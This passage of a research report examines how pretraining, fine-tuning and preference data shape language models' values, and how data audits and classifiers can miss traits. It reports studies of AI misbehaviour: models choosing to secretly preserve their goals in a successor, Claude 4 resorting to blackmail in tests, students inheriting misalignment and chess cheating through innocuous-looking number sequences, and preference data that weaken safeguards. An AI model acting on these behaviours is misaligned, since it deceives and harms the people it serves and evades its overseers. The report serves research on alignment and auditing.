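Here π is the probability that the model now gives an answer, π₀ is that probability before this stage of training, β is a constant and σ converts any number into one between 0 and 1. The loss falls as the better answer becomes more likely relative to the worse one. If both answers support immigration, making the model more likely to express support raises both terms by about the same amount, and the loss hardly changes. Training therefore favors whatever distinguishes the better answer from the worse one, such as its length.

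To test the explanation, the researchers built a dataset with a large gap. A Qwen model wrote a supportive and an opposing answer to each of 9,453 prompts. In one version of the data the supportive answer counted as better, and in the other the opposing answer did. The smaller Llama model, after fine-tuning on WildChat, changed as follows on immigration:

| Method | Change in support when supportive answers count as better | Change in opposition when opposing answers count as better |
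|---|---|---|
| PPO | 0.00 | +0.08 |
| DPO | +0.53 | +0.46 |
| SimPO | +0.15 | +0.02 |

Preference data can change a model's values, at least with DPO. Bhatia and colleagues argue that DPO strengthens stances the model already takes and moves it only part of the way towards stances it rarely takes. That claim fits the results on immigration better than those on abortion, where DPO raised support by 0.84 with one version of the data and opposition by 0.90 with the other.

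The paper attributes PPO's small effect to the penalty for moving away from the fine-tuned model, and weakening that penalty did allow larger changes. PPO's effect also seems to depend on the model it starts from. For models fine-tuned on Alpaca, the paper reports that PPO raised opposition to immigration by 0.37. However, it prints the same magnitudes for the Llama and Qwen models, so one set is probably a copying error.

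An auditor with access to preference data can measure the value gap before anyone trains a model on the data. A small gap on immigration would suggest that a model's stance on it came from an earlier training stage.

### Reward models inherit leanings from their base models

Developers usually build a reward model by training an existing language model further on preference pairs. *Reward Models Inherit Value Biases from Pretraining* (Christian, Thompson and colleagues, 2026) examined ten leading reward models, some built on Llama and others on Google's Gemma, to see whether the original model's leanings survive this training.

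The researchers had the reward model score every token in its vocabulary as the answer to a question such as "What, in one word, is the greatest thing ever?" They used 54 versions of the question, half of them about the worst thing. They then compared the ranks of words that psychologists associate with agency (individual goals and achievement) and with communion (relationships with other people).

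The Llama-based models ranked agency words higher, and communion words lower, than the Gemma-based models did. In one pair with the same developer and preference data, the Llama version gave its top scores to forms of "Freedom" and the Gemma version to forms of "Love". But even the Llama-based models had more communion words than agency words among their ten highest-scoring answers, 3.67 against 2.33 on average.

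The same difference appeared in the probabilities that the underlying language models assigned to these words, including in versions with no fine-tuning. This suggests that the difference originated in pretraining, but it doesn't identify the texts responsible. Meta and Google haven't published the pretraining data for these models, and the two model families also differ in other ways.

The inheritance matters because the base model then affects the finished chatbot by two routes. In theory, training against a reward model produces these probabilities:

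New probability = base probability × exp(β × reward) / Z

The constant β sets how much the reward counts, and Z makes the probabilities add up to one. Suppose the base model gives "Freedom" a probability of 20% and "Love" 10%. If both words get the same reward, "Freedom" stays twice as likely. If the reward model comes from the same base and also scores "Freedom" higher, training widens the difference. Relaxing the penalty for departing from the base model would weaken the influence of the base model's probabilities, but not the influence of the reward model's scores.

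Christian and colleagues also trained their own reward models from Llama and Gemma, using the same data and settings for both. With about 77,000 preference pairs, the gap between the two narrowed during the first third of training and then stayed open. Closing it took roughly 100,000 pairs or more. In another test, a gap between Qwen and the other two families remained after 100,000 pairs. Publicly available models trained on more than 630,000 pairs still differed markedly, although their training method is designed to preserve some of the base model's abilities.

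One-word answers are a narrow test, and a preference for "Freedom" is weak evidence of a position on taxation. Still, the experiment held the preference data and training procedure constant, so neither can explain the difference.

### Pretraining text about AI

Comparing Llama with Gemma can't isolate the effect of a particular kind of text. Tice and colleagues tested the effect of text about AI by pretraining models with 6.9 billion weights on 500 billion tokens and varying only that text. One model was trained on the ordinary web corpus and another on the same corpus filtered with the blocklist. Two more were trained on the ordinary corpus plus about 1% synthetic documents about AI systems in high-stakes situations. The AI systems behaved badly in one model's documents and well in the other's.

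The researchers then told each model that it was an AI assistant and gave it scenarios with two possible actions. In one scenario, the assistant can design its successor to serve its developers' goals or to secretly preserve the assistant's own goals. The table gives the share of questions on which each model chose the action the researchers had labelled misaligned.

| Pretraining data | Questions matched by synthetic documents | Other questions |
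|---|---|---|
| Ordinary corpus | 45% | 40% |
| Most discussion of AI removed | 31% | 22% |
| Documents about badly behaved AI added | 51% | 40% |
| Documents about well-behaved AI added | 9% | 6% |

The second column of percentages is the better evidence. The researchers generated thousands of documents around each question in the first set, so the fall to 9% could reflect familiarity with those scenarios. They generated none for the other questions, and the rate there still fell from 40% to 6%.

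All four models then went through the same supervised fine-tuning and DPO. When instructed to be helpful, honest and harmless, the model pretrained on text about well-behaved AI chose the misaligned action 9% of the time, compared with 34% for the model pretrained on the ordinary corpus. The model pretrained on text about badly behaved AI also did better than the ordinary one, so pretraining had a lasting effect in both cases, but not always in the expected direction.

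OpenAI's *How far does alignment midtraining generalize?*, published in March 2026, reports a less encouraging test of the same documents. The researchers trained a model similar to o4-mini on them after its pretraining, then trained it to reason through mathematics and programming problems. Documents about good and bad AI still pushed the results on Tice and colleagues' questions in opposite directions, but by smaller amounts. The two kinds of document gave similar results in most tests based on conversations, and the average difference between them was not significant in tests where the model carried out tasks.

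The type of document may explain part of the disagreement. Kutasov and colleagues used documents about Claude's constitution and stories about AI systems that act on its principles. In a fictional scenario where the model could blackmail someone, this material cut the rate of blackmail from 65% to 19%. Across their tests, such improvements lasted through later reinforcement learning.

Researchers also disagree about timing. Tice and colleagues got most of the benefit from adding documents in the last 1% of the base model's training, but Minder and colleagues found that starting early mattered. They inserted short first-person comments, based on a constitution they had written, into about 10% of pretraining documents. A model with 3 billion weights that was trained on these comments throughout pretraining put truthfulness and justice first when values conflicted. A model trained on the same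 comments only at the end put learning and creativity first, as did models trained without them. The early comments improved choices in dilemmas only when the fine-tuning examples used the same voice and principles, and they didn't change the order of values in smaller models.

### Pretraining against fine-tuning

Bhatia and colleagues call supervised fine-tuning the dominant source of a model's values, which seems to conflict with the evidence for pretraining. Much of the conflict arises because their measure, drift magnitude, subtracts the base model's stance and so excludes whatever pretraining contributed to it. They compare fine-tuning with preference optimisation and leave pretraining for future work. Ceron, Nikolaev and colleagues (2025), in *What Is The Political Content in LLMs' Pre- and Post-Training Data?*, found that the political stances of most base models already correlate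 with those in training data.

The experiments also tested different things. Bhatia and colleagues classified written answers about public issues, Christian and colleagues ranked single words, and Tice and colleagues counted choices in stories about AI. A model could change its answers on immigration within a few hundred training steps without changing its predictions about how AI systems behave. None of these studies compares the effects of pretraining and fine-tuning on the same value with the same test, so they can't show how much each stage contributes in general.

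They do agree that later training often leaves earlier leanings in place when it doesn't address them. Kutasov and colleagues suggest this is why Claude 4 sometimes resorted to blackmail in tests. Its safety training consisted mostly of ordinary conversations, and they think that in the unfamiliar situation of having tools and a goal, it fell back on what pretraining had taught it about AI characters. In a related test, Claude misbehaved more when the scenario gave the AI a different name, which fits their explanation without proving it.

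Earlier training can also change what a model learns from later examples. In *Model Spec Midtraining*, Li, Wichers and colleagues (2026) trained two copies of a Llama base model on documents that gave different reasons for the same cheese preferences. The first copy's documents explained them by a concern for affordability, and the second's by a liking for American things. The researchers then fine-tuned both copies on the same conversations expressing those preferences, such as liking cream cheese more than Brie. Afterwards the first copy favoured cheaper options in art, transport and fashion, and the second took more pro-American positions on political questions. An auditor with only the fine-tuning data would have had no reason to expect the two models to differ.

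## Reading the training data for values

An auditor who has a model's training data can look for values in it before training starts. The main difficulty is its size. One person reading 250 words a minute without a break would need more than 30,000 years to read the 5.9 trillion tokens of Olmo 3's pretraining corpus. Auditors therefore read a few hundred or a few thousand texts closely, use them to train or test an automatic classifier, and run the classifier on the rest.

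### How a dataset audit works

The auditor starts by drawing a random sample from the whole corpus. A corpus may store its web pages, books and scientific papers one after another, so the first million documents could all be of one kind. Reservoir sampling draws a random sample in a single pass, even if the auditor doesn't know the size of the corpus in advance. To sample N documents, the auditor's program keeps the first N, then keeps each later document with probability N/i, where i is its position in the corpus. Each newly kept document replaces a randomly chosen one already in the sample. This gives every document in the corpus the same chance of ending up in the final sample.

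The auditor next defines the categories in terms that someone else could apply. Her own views can most easily influence the audit at this step. To define "left-leaning", for instance, she has to decide how to classify an article that supports both free trade and higher welfare spending.

At least two people then label the same texts independently. Simple agreement can look better than it is when one label is very common. Two people who each call 90% of texts neutral would agree on 82% of them even if they labelled at random (0.9 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.1). Cohen's kappa corrects for this:

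κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

If the two people agree on 91% of the texts, kappa is 0.09/0.18, or 0.5, which is only moderate. A low kappa usually means that the definitions are vague or the question is hard.

The auditor can now train a small model on the hand-labelled texts, or give a large language model the definitions and ask it to apply them. She measures the classifier's recall and precision on labelled texts it hasn't seen. Recall is the share of left-leaning texts that it labels left, and precision is the share of the texts it labels left that do lean left. If both are acceptable, she runs it on the whole sample.

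Early audits were simpler. *Documenting Large Webtext Corpora* (2021) examined C4, a cleaned-up crawl of the web. It reproduced a language model's known bias in favour of the word "Jewish" over "Arab", then found a sentiment gap of 7.5% in the same direction in C4's text about the two groups. The gap was 4.5% in the corpus's New York Times articles and absent in those from Al Jazeera. Later that year, Abeba Birhane and colleagues searched LAION-400M, a set of 400 million captioned images. According to *Crawl the Web, Absorb the Bias*, a short article on their audit, "CEO" returned only men, and "Korean" returned sexually explicit pictures of women. The dataset's makers had filtered it with CLIP, a model that scores how well a caption fits an image. CLIP gave a passing score to a portrait of a female astronaut captioned as a "smiling housewife", probably because it was also trained on data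 from the web. Auditors who use language models as classifiers risk introducing similar biases.

### Political text in six training datasets

Ceron and colleagues applied the full procedure to political content. The 2026 revision of their paper covers Olmo 3 and two older open models, Falcon 2 and Pythia. They chose these three models because almost none of the training data overlaps. They sampled 500,000 documents from Olmo 3's main pretraining corpus and 200,000 from most of the other datasets, skipping the code and mathematics parts. They then removed documents that weren't in English.

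Two language models, Qwen 3.5 and Gemma 4, labelled each document left, right or neutral. Their instructions were to consider vocabulary ("death tax" suggests the right, "estate tax" the left), the positions a text takes, and what it leaves out. If only one model labelled a document neutral, the other model's label was used. If one labelled it left and the other right, Gemma's label was used.

| Dataset | Use | Left | Right | Left-to-right ratio |
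|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dolma 3 | Olmo 3, main pretraining | 3.84% | 2.17% | 1.77 |
| Dolmino 3 | Olmo 3, later pretraining | 3.06% | 1.85% | 1.66 |
| RefinedWeb | Falcon 2, pretraining | 3.13% | 1.38% | 2.27 |
| The Pile | Pythia, pretraining | 4.46% | 1.75% | 2.55 |
| Dolci SFT | Olmo 3, supervised fine-tuning | 2.27% | 0.36% | 6.28 |
| Dolci DPO | Olmo 3, preference optimisation | 1.88% | 0.42% | 4.46 |

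On average, 5.4% of the pretraining documents and 2.5% of the fine-tuning documents got a political label. The political content in the fine-tuning data is much more one-sided. Of nearly 145,000 fine-tuning documents, only 523 got the label "right". The keywords of the main topics in the fine-tuning datasets include "stereotypes", "harmful" and "inclusive", so some of this material is probably an assistant declining to endorse a stereotype, which not everybody would call left-leaning.

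The researchers also counted articles from 94 popular American news sites, which they classed as left or right from human ratings of individual articles. In Dolma 3, 84.6% of these articles came from left-leaning sites. The classifier found a lean in the same direction, but 74 of the 94 sites are left-leaning, so a corpus that drew equally from every site would get 79% of these articles from left-leaning ones. The figure for Dolmino 3 was 79.9%. The count mostly reflects which news sites are popular and how people rated them.

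In this study, "neutral" covers both texts with no politics in them and political texts with no visible lean, such as an even-handed account of a tax reform. When the researchers sorted 30,000 neutral documents by topic, the largest group was casual conversation, but 658 were about government and elections. So 5.4% is the share of documents that visibly take a side, and the share about politics is higher.

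The instructions define left and right in American terms, with left as Democratic or progressive and right as Republican or conservative. But Narendra Modi's government in India is a common topic in both RefinedWeb and the Pile, and the classifier has to label articles about it by which American party they resemble. Ceron and colleagues don't treat a 1 to 1 ratio of left to right as correct. They argue that developers should document the make-up of their data whatever it is.

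### Comparing the data with the models' answers

To compare data with models, the researchers needed something finer than left and right. They had GPT-5.4 mini label documents as supporting, opposing or neutral on eight policies, including a larger welfare state, stricter limits on migration, and law and order. Two people had first labelled 200 documents by hand as a test set. Their kappa ranged from 0.89 on environmental protection to 0.48 on restrictive financial policy, so on some issues the researchers were testing the classifier against a standard that the people themselves only half shared. The stance of a whole dataset on a policy is:

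Dataset stance = (S − O) / (S + O)

S is the number of documents that support the policy, and O is the number that oppose it. In RefinedWeb, 658 documents support a larger welfare state and 310 oppose it, so the stance is (658 − 310)/(658 + 310), or 0.36. On restricting migration, 234 support and 280 oppose, so the stance is −0.09. The formula excludes neutral documents. It also doesn't reflect how many documents take a side, so 66 in support and 31 opposed would also give 0.36.

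For the models, the researchers took 239 statements from online questionnaires that help voters in seven European countries choose a party. One proposes free childcare for all parents on at least three days a week. They put each statement in six wordings, including a negated one and a reversed one, combined these with 12 sets of instructions, and sampled 30 answers to each combination. This makes 2,160 answers per statement. A model that simply agrees with everything will agree with a statement and with its opposite, and will end up near zero. The model's stance on a policy is an average over the n relevant statements:

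Model stance = (1/n) × Σ (a_j × r_j)

Here a_j is +1 if agreeing with statement j means supporting the policy and −1 if it means opposing it. r_j ranges from −1 for consistent disagreement to +1 for consistent agreement.

Each model and each dataset now has eight numbers, one per policy. The correlation between the two sets averaged 0.88 across model-dataset pairs. For Olmo 3 it was between 0.91 and 0.96, depending on the training stage. For Falcon 2 it was 0.88, with a 95% confidence interval of 0.46 to 0.98. For Pythia, which gave many invalid answers, it was 0.66 and not statistically significant. The intervals are wide because there are only eight policies.

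The figure of 0.88 is also less impressive than it sounds, because the policies are named so that supporting them counts as left-leaning for four and right-leaning for the other four. Any model and dataset that both lean left will therefore score above zero on the first four and below zero on the rest, which produces a high correlation by itself. Based on the paper's own counts, a hypothetical model that scored exactly 0.5 on every left-leaning policy and −0.5 on every right-leaning one would have a correlation of 0.91 with RefinedWeb. That is higher than the 0.88 for Falcon 2, which actually trained on RefinedWeb.

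The correlation also can't link a model's stances to its own training data in particular, because the four pretraining datasets correlate with one another at 0.96 on average, and RefinedWeb and the Pile at 0.997. Falcon 2's stances must therefore correlate with the Pile at between 0.84 and 0.91, although Falcon 2 didn't train on it. The study does provide good evidence that the datasets and the models lean the same way on most issues. None of the datasets leans right, so the study can't show whether a model would have followed one that did. To find out whether the documents cause the stances, someone would have to change the data and train again.

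In at least one study, a simple count of the data failed to predict a model's preferences. *In Agents We Trust, but Who Do Agents Trust?* (2026) ranked news sources by how strongly language models favoured them. For each source, it also counted the pretraining documents that contained both the source's name and the phrase "journalistic standards", and the counts didn't match the rankings. This evidence is limited because the models' actual training data weren't public, so the study searched similar corpora instead. A document that contains both terms may also be criticising the source.

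### How classifier errors change the ratio

In Dolma 3, the classifier labelled 18,196 documents left and 10,260 right, a ratio of 1.77 to 1. The paper gives a 95% confidence interval of 1.73 to 1.82, which reflects sampling error but not errors in the classifier's labels.

Some of the labels are wrong. On a test set of 2,923 news articles that people had rated, the classifier's recall was 0.59 for left-leaning articles and 0.75 for right-leaning ones, so it missed a larger share of the left-leaning articles. If it did the same in Dolma 3, the true counts would be 18,196/0.59, or about 30,800, and 10,260/0.75, or about 13,700, which would raise the ratio of left to right from 1.77 to 2.25. On a smaller test set of documents from the training data itself, recall was 0.81 and 0.89, and the same correction gives a ratio of 1.95. By either test, the missed documents make the data look more balanced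 than it is.

This correction does not account for false alarms, which are neutral documents that the classifier labels left or right. On the news articles, about four in five political labels were correct, with a precision of 0.83 for left and 0.80 for right. Those figures may not hold for Dolma 3, because precision depends on the proportion of neutral documents, and the researchers had removed neutral articles from the test set until they made up only 39% of it. The classifier gave a political label to 14% of these neutral articles, or about 160, compared with some 1,150 political articles that it labelled correctly.

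About 94% of Dolma 3 is neutral. If the classifier had wrongly given political labels to 14% of the roughly 445,000 neutral documents, it would have made about 62,000 errors, more than twice the 28,456 political labels it gave in total. Its false positive rate on Dolma 3 must therefore be much lower than 14%, which makes sense because a chat about a film is easier to recognise as neutral than a news report from Congress.

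Nobody has measured how often the classifier labels neutral documents as political, because the test set contained only left-leaning and right-leaning documents. Even a 1% rate would produce about 4,450 false alarms, nearly one in six of the political labels. If these were split equally between left and right, removing them would raise the left-to-right ratio from 1.77 to 1.99. If they were all labelled left, removing them would lower the ratio to 1.34. If the classifier had wrongly labelled 1.8% of the neutral documents left and none of them right, the corpus would have no lean.

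Errors that lopsided are unlikely. The low recall for left-leaning articles suggests that the classifier, if anything, applies that label too rarely. So Dolma 3 probably does contain more left-leaning than right-leaning documents, as American raters would judge them, but 1.77 is a rough figure. The ratio of 6.28 in the fine-tuning data could withstand much larger errors without reversing, although false alarms could distort it too. It would be easy to check both ratios by reading a few hundred documents drawn at random from each of the classifier's three categories.

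*Large Language Model Hacking* (Baumann, Röttger and colleagues, 2025) measured how often labelling errors lead researchers to a wrong conclusion. The study repeated 37 labelling tasks from published social science with 18 language models and used the labels to test 2,361 hypotheses, such as whether Conservative manifestos take more right-wing economic positions than Labour ones. With the best models tested, about 31% of the conclusions were wrong. For classifying ideology, the figure passed 65% with some models and prompts. Newer models may do better, but labelling accuracy was a surprisingly weak guide to the risk of a wrong conclusion. The risk was highest when results were close to the threshold of statistical significance. Using 100 human labels and no machine labels kept false positives to around 10%, though a sample that small will miss many real differences.

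### Fixed categories in preference data

Preference data record two answers and which one a rater picked, so an auditor needs to read them differently from other training data, examining the choices as well as what the answers say.

The first attempt at a general audit was by Obi, Pant and colleagues (2024), in *Value Imprint*. They searched nine journals of philosophy, ethics and technology studies for papers on human values and grouped what they found into seven categories. Five annotators labelled the same 200 items from Anthropic's HH-RLHF dataset and reached an agreement of 0.85 on Krippendorff's alpha, a relative of kappa that allows more than two people. The team then labelled 6,501 items by hand:

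| Category | Share of hand-labelled items |
|---|---|
| Information seeking | 37.0% |
| Wisdom and knowledge | 30.8% |
| Duty and accountability | 9.5% |
| Civility and tolerance | 7.6% |
| Empathy and helpfulness | 6.1% |
| Well-being and peace | 5.9% |
| Justice, human and animal rights | 3.1% |

They trained a classifier on these labels and ran it on all of HH-RLHF and two other datasets. People checked 500 of its labels and found 84% correct. That accuracy is respectable for the large categories but not for the small ones. For example, the classifier put only 1.76% of HH-RLHF's preferred answers under justice and rights, and with an overall error rate of 16%, that share could easily be off by a factor of two.

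A bigger problem is that the categories describe what the user wanted, not what the answer favoured, let alone what the rater favoured. A question about which branch of the military has the most personnel counts as "wisdom and knowledge", and a question about losing ten pounds counts as "well-being and peace". In HH-RLHF, 33.84% of the preferred answers fell under wisdom and knowledge, as did 33.71% of the rejected ones. For justice and rights, the two percentages were identical.

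This is almost inevitable, because both answers in a pair respond to the same conversation. The classifier also processed at most 128 tokens of each item, so in longer conversations it may have missed the part where the two versions differ. The researchers looked at only one answer from each pair in another dataset, and the third dataset consists of single answers to instructions. *Value Imprint* is a reasonable survey of what people ask chatbots about, but it shows little about which values the raters rewarded.

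Reading thousands of items by hand turned up things that the percentages don't show. In one pair, a user asked how to make society less beneficial to women, and the preferred answer suggested changing the definition of a woman and calling women "Wombo".

### Letting the data supply the categories

Movva, Milli and colleagues (2026), by contrast, set no categories in advance in *What's in My Human Feedback?*. They first used an embedding model to turn each of the two answers into a long list of numbers that represents its content, then subtracted one list from the other. The subtraction largely cancels out what the answers share, including most of the topic, and leaves mainly their differences.

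The difference is still a list of numbers that nobody can interpret, so the researchers trained a sparse autoencoder on it, a small network that learns to rebuild its input from a few building blocks called features. Theirs had 32 features for each dataset and used about four for any one pair. To name a feature, they showed a language model five pairs where the feature was strong and asked how the answers differed. A second model judged about 300 other pairs using only that description, and the researchers dropped any feature whose description didn't predict where it appeared.

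The method so far, which hasn't used the raters' choices, shows what the researchers call measurable preferences, the differences between answers on which a rater could have expressed a view. If both answers to every question about religion are secular, no rater can show a preference for a traditional one. Two of the datasets, PRISM and Community Alignment, gave raters the same instruction to hold conversations about values. PRISM's answers came from 21 models and differ mostly in style and in whether they engage with the question. Community Alignment's answers came from a single model asked for diverse values, and they differ more in substance. A developer can check how the answers differ before paying anyone to rate them.

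The last step brings in the choices, through a logistic regression for each feature:

Probability that A wins = σ(α + β × z + γ × ℓ)

Here z is how much more of the feature answer A has than answer B, ℓ is the difference in length, and σ turns any number into a probability. Raters often favour longer answers regardless of content, so the formula includes ℓ to account for length. The coefficient β then shows whether raters favoured the feature after that adjustment. The researchers convert β into a change in win rate, which is easier to read.

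They analysed seven datasets: LMArena, Community Alignment, HH-RLHF, PRISM, Reddit comments, PKU-SafeRLHF and the Tulu 3 mixture. They removed questions with an objectively correct answer, such as mathematics problems. Some of the results:

| Dataset | Feature of the answer | Change in win rate |
|---|---|---|
| LMArena | Refuses the request | −31% |
| LMArena | Uses headings, lists and bold type | +19% |
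| HH-RLHF | Goes along with a violent or illegal request | −14% |
| PRISM | Won't give an opinion on a controversial topic | −14% |
| PRISM | Asserts a definite opinion | −8% |
| PRISM | Neutral tone, no partisan language | +9% |
| Community Alignment | Emphasises sustainability | −34% |
| Reddit | Informal language or slang | +7% |

LMArena is a public website where users compare answers from two unnamed models and vote for one. Its users' strongest preference was against refusals. When the researchers looked at the pairs, they found that refusing had often been right, and that users had voted for the answer with unsafe content. HH-RLHF's raters preferred refusals. Developers often mix such datasets, and a model trained on the mixture would learn from contradictory examples of when to refuse.

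The examples suggest that Community Alignment's raters disliked answers that brought up sustainability when the question had nothing to do with it. Reading the feature's name literally could give the impression that they disliked environmentalism itself, though 75% of them placed themselves in the centre or on the left. A model might still learn to avoid the subject even where it is relevant.

Movva and colleagues swapped the winner and loser in the LMArena pairs where the refusal feature was strongest, then trained a small reward model on the altered data. Accuracy on the safety part of a standard test rose from 8.9% with the original votes to 46.2% with 1,000 swaps, and the other scores barely changed. Random guessing would score 25%, so training on the original votes had made the reward model prefer unsafe answers. This is stronger evidence than a correlation because the researchers changed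 the data and observed the effect on the model. However, they didn't use the reward model to train a chatbot.

When predicting raters' choices, the features improved on chance by about two-thirds as much as a full reward model did. Some Community Alignment raters had explained their choices in writing, and 60% of these explanations matched at least one of the four active features, compared with 33% for four randomly chosen inactive features. But the active features leave about a third of the reward model's improvement unexplained, and some of that could concern values.

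An average can also hide disagreement. Community Alignment's raters preferred bulleted lists to paragraphs by a wide margin, but the researchers estimate that 18% of them preferred paragraphs. Some choices may not express a preference at all. Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026) argue in *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* that people asked about values often make up an answer on the spot. In their analysis of two datasets, removing the least consistent raters reversed the majority's verdict on harmfulness for 18.6% of prompts.

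### What each approach can miss

Discovered categories are better at revealing things nobody suspected. With a predefined list, someone would have had to suspect that LMArena's users voted for unsafe answers before including that category. *Anatomy of Post-Training* (Bhalla, Loeffler and colleagues, 2026) used a similar method to compare preferred and rejected answers in Dolci, the preference data made for Olmo 3. It found that training on these data made a model's safeguards easier to bypass with prompts than they had been after supervised fine-tuning. Ceron and colleagues could not have found this with the left and right labels they gave to Dolci.

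The method also works on ordinary text. *Towards data-centric interpretability with sparse autoencoders* treats features as tags and looks for pairs of tags that occur together unusually often. As a test, the researchers hid some conservative opinions written in an academic style in a collection of 10,000 texts. Their method found the pattern even when there were very few such texts, whereas a language model that read the collection and looked for odd combinations found it only sometimes. But the tags did badly at grouping tweets by sentiment or emotion, which is a fairly basic part of reading for values.

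Fixed categories can show that a value is missing from a dataset, whereas an autoencoder trained on the differences between answers finds only differences that are present. Liu, Bhatia and colleagues (2026), in *Predicting Alignment Generalization with Value Representations*, started from 66 values in Anthropic's constitution and searched six public preference datasets for pairs in which one answer clearly followed a value better than the other. They wanted 4,000 pairs for each value and had to drop 17 values because the datasets had too few. A developer who hoped to teach those 17 from public preference data would learn that these datasets don't have enough suitable pairs. Fixed categories also let an auditor compare two datasets, or the same dataset a year apart, on the same scale. Because each of their autoencoders produced its own features, Movva and colleagues compared datasets by choosing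 a dozen features and having a language model look for them in 10,000 random pairs from each dataset.

A sensible audit would use discovered features to suggest values for a fixed list, then use the list to measure them. But even with accurate labels, an auditor can't be sure what a model will learn. Liu and colleagues trained models on one value at a time and measured how their behaviour changed on the others. How similar two values sounded in writing barely predicted whether training on one would strengthen the other, with a rank correlation of 0.05. Similarity in the models' internal activity when they applied the two values was a better predictor, at 0.45, but an auditor who has only the text can't measure it.

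## Traits carried by data that look harmless

An auditor can label every text in a dataset correctly and still be wrong about what a model will learn from it. In some experiments, models have picked up preferences from data that contained only numbers. In others, each item had an obvious flaw, such as a security hole in a piece of code, but the trained model also gave harmful answers to questions unrelated to code.

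### Number sequences that pass on a preference

Developers often train one model, the student, on text produced by another, the teacher. Cloud, Le and colleagues (2025) showed in *Subliminal Learning* that a student can acquire a teacher's traits even when the text seems unrelated to them. In their main experiment, they used the system prompt, the standing instructions a model receives before a conversation, to tell a version of OpenAI's GPT-4.1 that it loved owls. They had this teacher continue lists of numbers and discarded any output that broke a strict format. Then they fine-tuned a fresh copy of the same model on the remaining lists, without the instruction about owls, and asked it for its favourite animal.

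The student chose its teacher's favourite animal more than 60% of the time, according to Nature Asia's *LLM traits can leak into other models through hidden signals in data* (2026). A student whose teacher had no favourite chose the same animal 12% of the time, so training on numbers can't by itself explain the change. The researchers got similar results with other animals, with trees, and with teachers that wrote code or worked through mathematics problems.

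The researchers also tested misaligned teachers, which were prone to harmful or deceptive answers. The student became misaligned too, even though the researchers had removed numbers with bad associations, such as 666. One student told a user who was tired of her husband that "the best solution is to murder him in his sleep", which Live Science used as the title of an article. In another version, the teacher wrote solutions to mathematics problems, and the researchers kept only those that were correct and looked harmless. The student again became misaligned, while students of well-behaved teachers did not.

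Cloud and colleagues looked for the traits in the data by asking language models to classify the texts, showing a model examples in its prompt, and reading many texts themselves. None of these methods worked reliably. A political classifier like the one Ceron and colleagues used would presumably, and correctly, label every list of numbers neutral.

Lists of numbers from a GPT-4.1 nano teacher changed a GPT-4.1 nano student but not a student based on Qwen2.5, so the numbers don't seem to contain a coded reference to owls that any clever reader could find. GPT-4.1 and GPT-4o passed traits to each other, probably because OpenAI trained both from the same checkpoint.

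### Why shared starting weights matter

Cloud and colleagues proved a theorem that helps to explain how data that look harmless can carry traits. If a teacher model and a student model begin with the same weights, training the student for one small step towards the teacher's output on any input also moves the student's weights towards the teacher's.

A model with two weights, a and b, shows why. Suppose the model's liking for owls is a, its output on a number task is a + b, and the teacher and student both start with a and b at 0. Raising the teacher's a to 1 gives it a liking for owls and also changes its output on the number task from 0 to 1. The student still outputs 0. Training it a small step towards the teacher's output raises both its weights, say to 0.1, because both contribute to that output. The student's liking for owls is now 0.1, although nobody trained it on owls.

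Suppose a student built differently outputs b − a on the number task. A training step that moves this output towards 1 raises b and lowers a, so the same data weaken this student's preference for owls.

Madl (2026), in *Channel Location Constrains the Auditability of Subliminal Learning*, gives an approximate formula for the first step, from which the general result follows. Let Δ be the difference between the teacher's weights and the shared starting weights, and let J record how much each output changes when each weight changes. If training minimises the squared difference between the two models' outputs, the student's first step is roughly proportional to JᵀJΔ. The overlap between this step and Δ is:

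Δ · (JᵀJΔ) = |JΔ|² ≥ 0

A square can't be negative, so the student moves either towards the teacher or at right angles to it. This argument covers only one small step, so we can't use it to predict how far thousands of steps will move the student or which of the teacher's traits will become visible.

Cloud and colleagues demonstrated the effect in a small network for recognising handwritten digits. They gave the network some extra outputs with no meaning and trained one version, the teacher, on the digits. Another version, the student, had the same starting weights but learned only to copy the teacher's extra outputs on images of random noise. The student could then recognise digits well above chance, though it had never trained on images of them.

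### How far the effect extends

Nature published an extended version of the work, *Language models transmit behavioural traits through hidden signals in data*, in April 2026. It relaxes the condition slightly, requiring the teacher and student to have the same or "behaviourally matched" base models. A summary by the DAIR.AI Academy, also titled *Subliminal Learning*, lists among the additions replications on Gemma and transfer between small digit networks with different starting weights. Cloud and colleagues acknowledge that a favourite animal is a simple trait and that more research is needed on how complex traits might transfer.

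Some of the same researchers followed up in October with *Beyond Owls* (Dubiński, Sztyber-Betley and colleagues, 2026). One teacher model cheated in a chess environment where cheating was the only way to win. Students trained on its number sequences tried to cheat in 58.3% of games, compared with 10.9% for the original model. Another teacher answered in French whenever a prompt contained a woman's name. Its student did the same for 23.5% of such prompts but never for prompts with men's names, so an auditor whose questions contained no women's names would have missed the behaviour.

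These students were always weaker than their teachers, and the results depended heavily on the training set-up. In the chess experiment, the students learned from the teacher's probabilities for each next token, which a dataset of plain text wouldn't include. Cheating at chess is also quite different from holding a position on immigration. However, *Verbalizing Subliminal Learning Effects Using Text Optimization* (Hu, Koyejo and Potts, 2026) cites an earlier experiment in which this kind of training shifted a model's sentiment towards political figures.

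Researchers disagree about how robust the effect is. In *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact*, Nief, Fu and colleagues (2026) attribute it to LoRA, a form of fine-tuning that freezes the original weights and trains a small add-on. In their tests, the effect was strongest when the add-on was of intermediate size and disappeared when they trained all the weights. It also depended on the system prompt. One student model named the wolf in 50.4% of its answers when the prompt matched the one used in training, but in only 12.9% when the prompt was empty, compared with 8.9% for the original model.

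Calling the effect an artifact now looks too strong. *Tracing Subliminal Learning Through Pretraining* (Tang, Anand and Paulo, 2026) reports the effect when training all the weights of a small model, Pythia-160M. It also reports transfer between models with different starting weights, pretraining data, sizes and designs, though it was usually much weaker. When teacher and student were the same Pythia model, 97% of students showed a stronger preference than any control student, and the median gain among them was 35.3 percentage points. When the starting weights and the order of the pretraining data differed, 19% of students exceeded every control, with a median gain of 0.8 points. A shared base model makes a large difference, but an auditor can't rule out transfer just because the two models differ.

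Tang and colleagues also replaced the teacher's numbers with random ones, preserving only how often the teacher had begun a list with each number. Pythia students still showed 40% to 92% of the original effect, and larger OLMo students 5% to 36%. Part of the signal can therefore lie in frequencies, which nobody can see in a single list. An auditor with the original model's lists for comparison might notice that some numbers were unusually common, but would have no reason to connect them with elephants.

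### Sycophancy in Olmo 3's preference data

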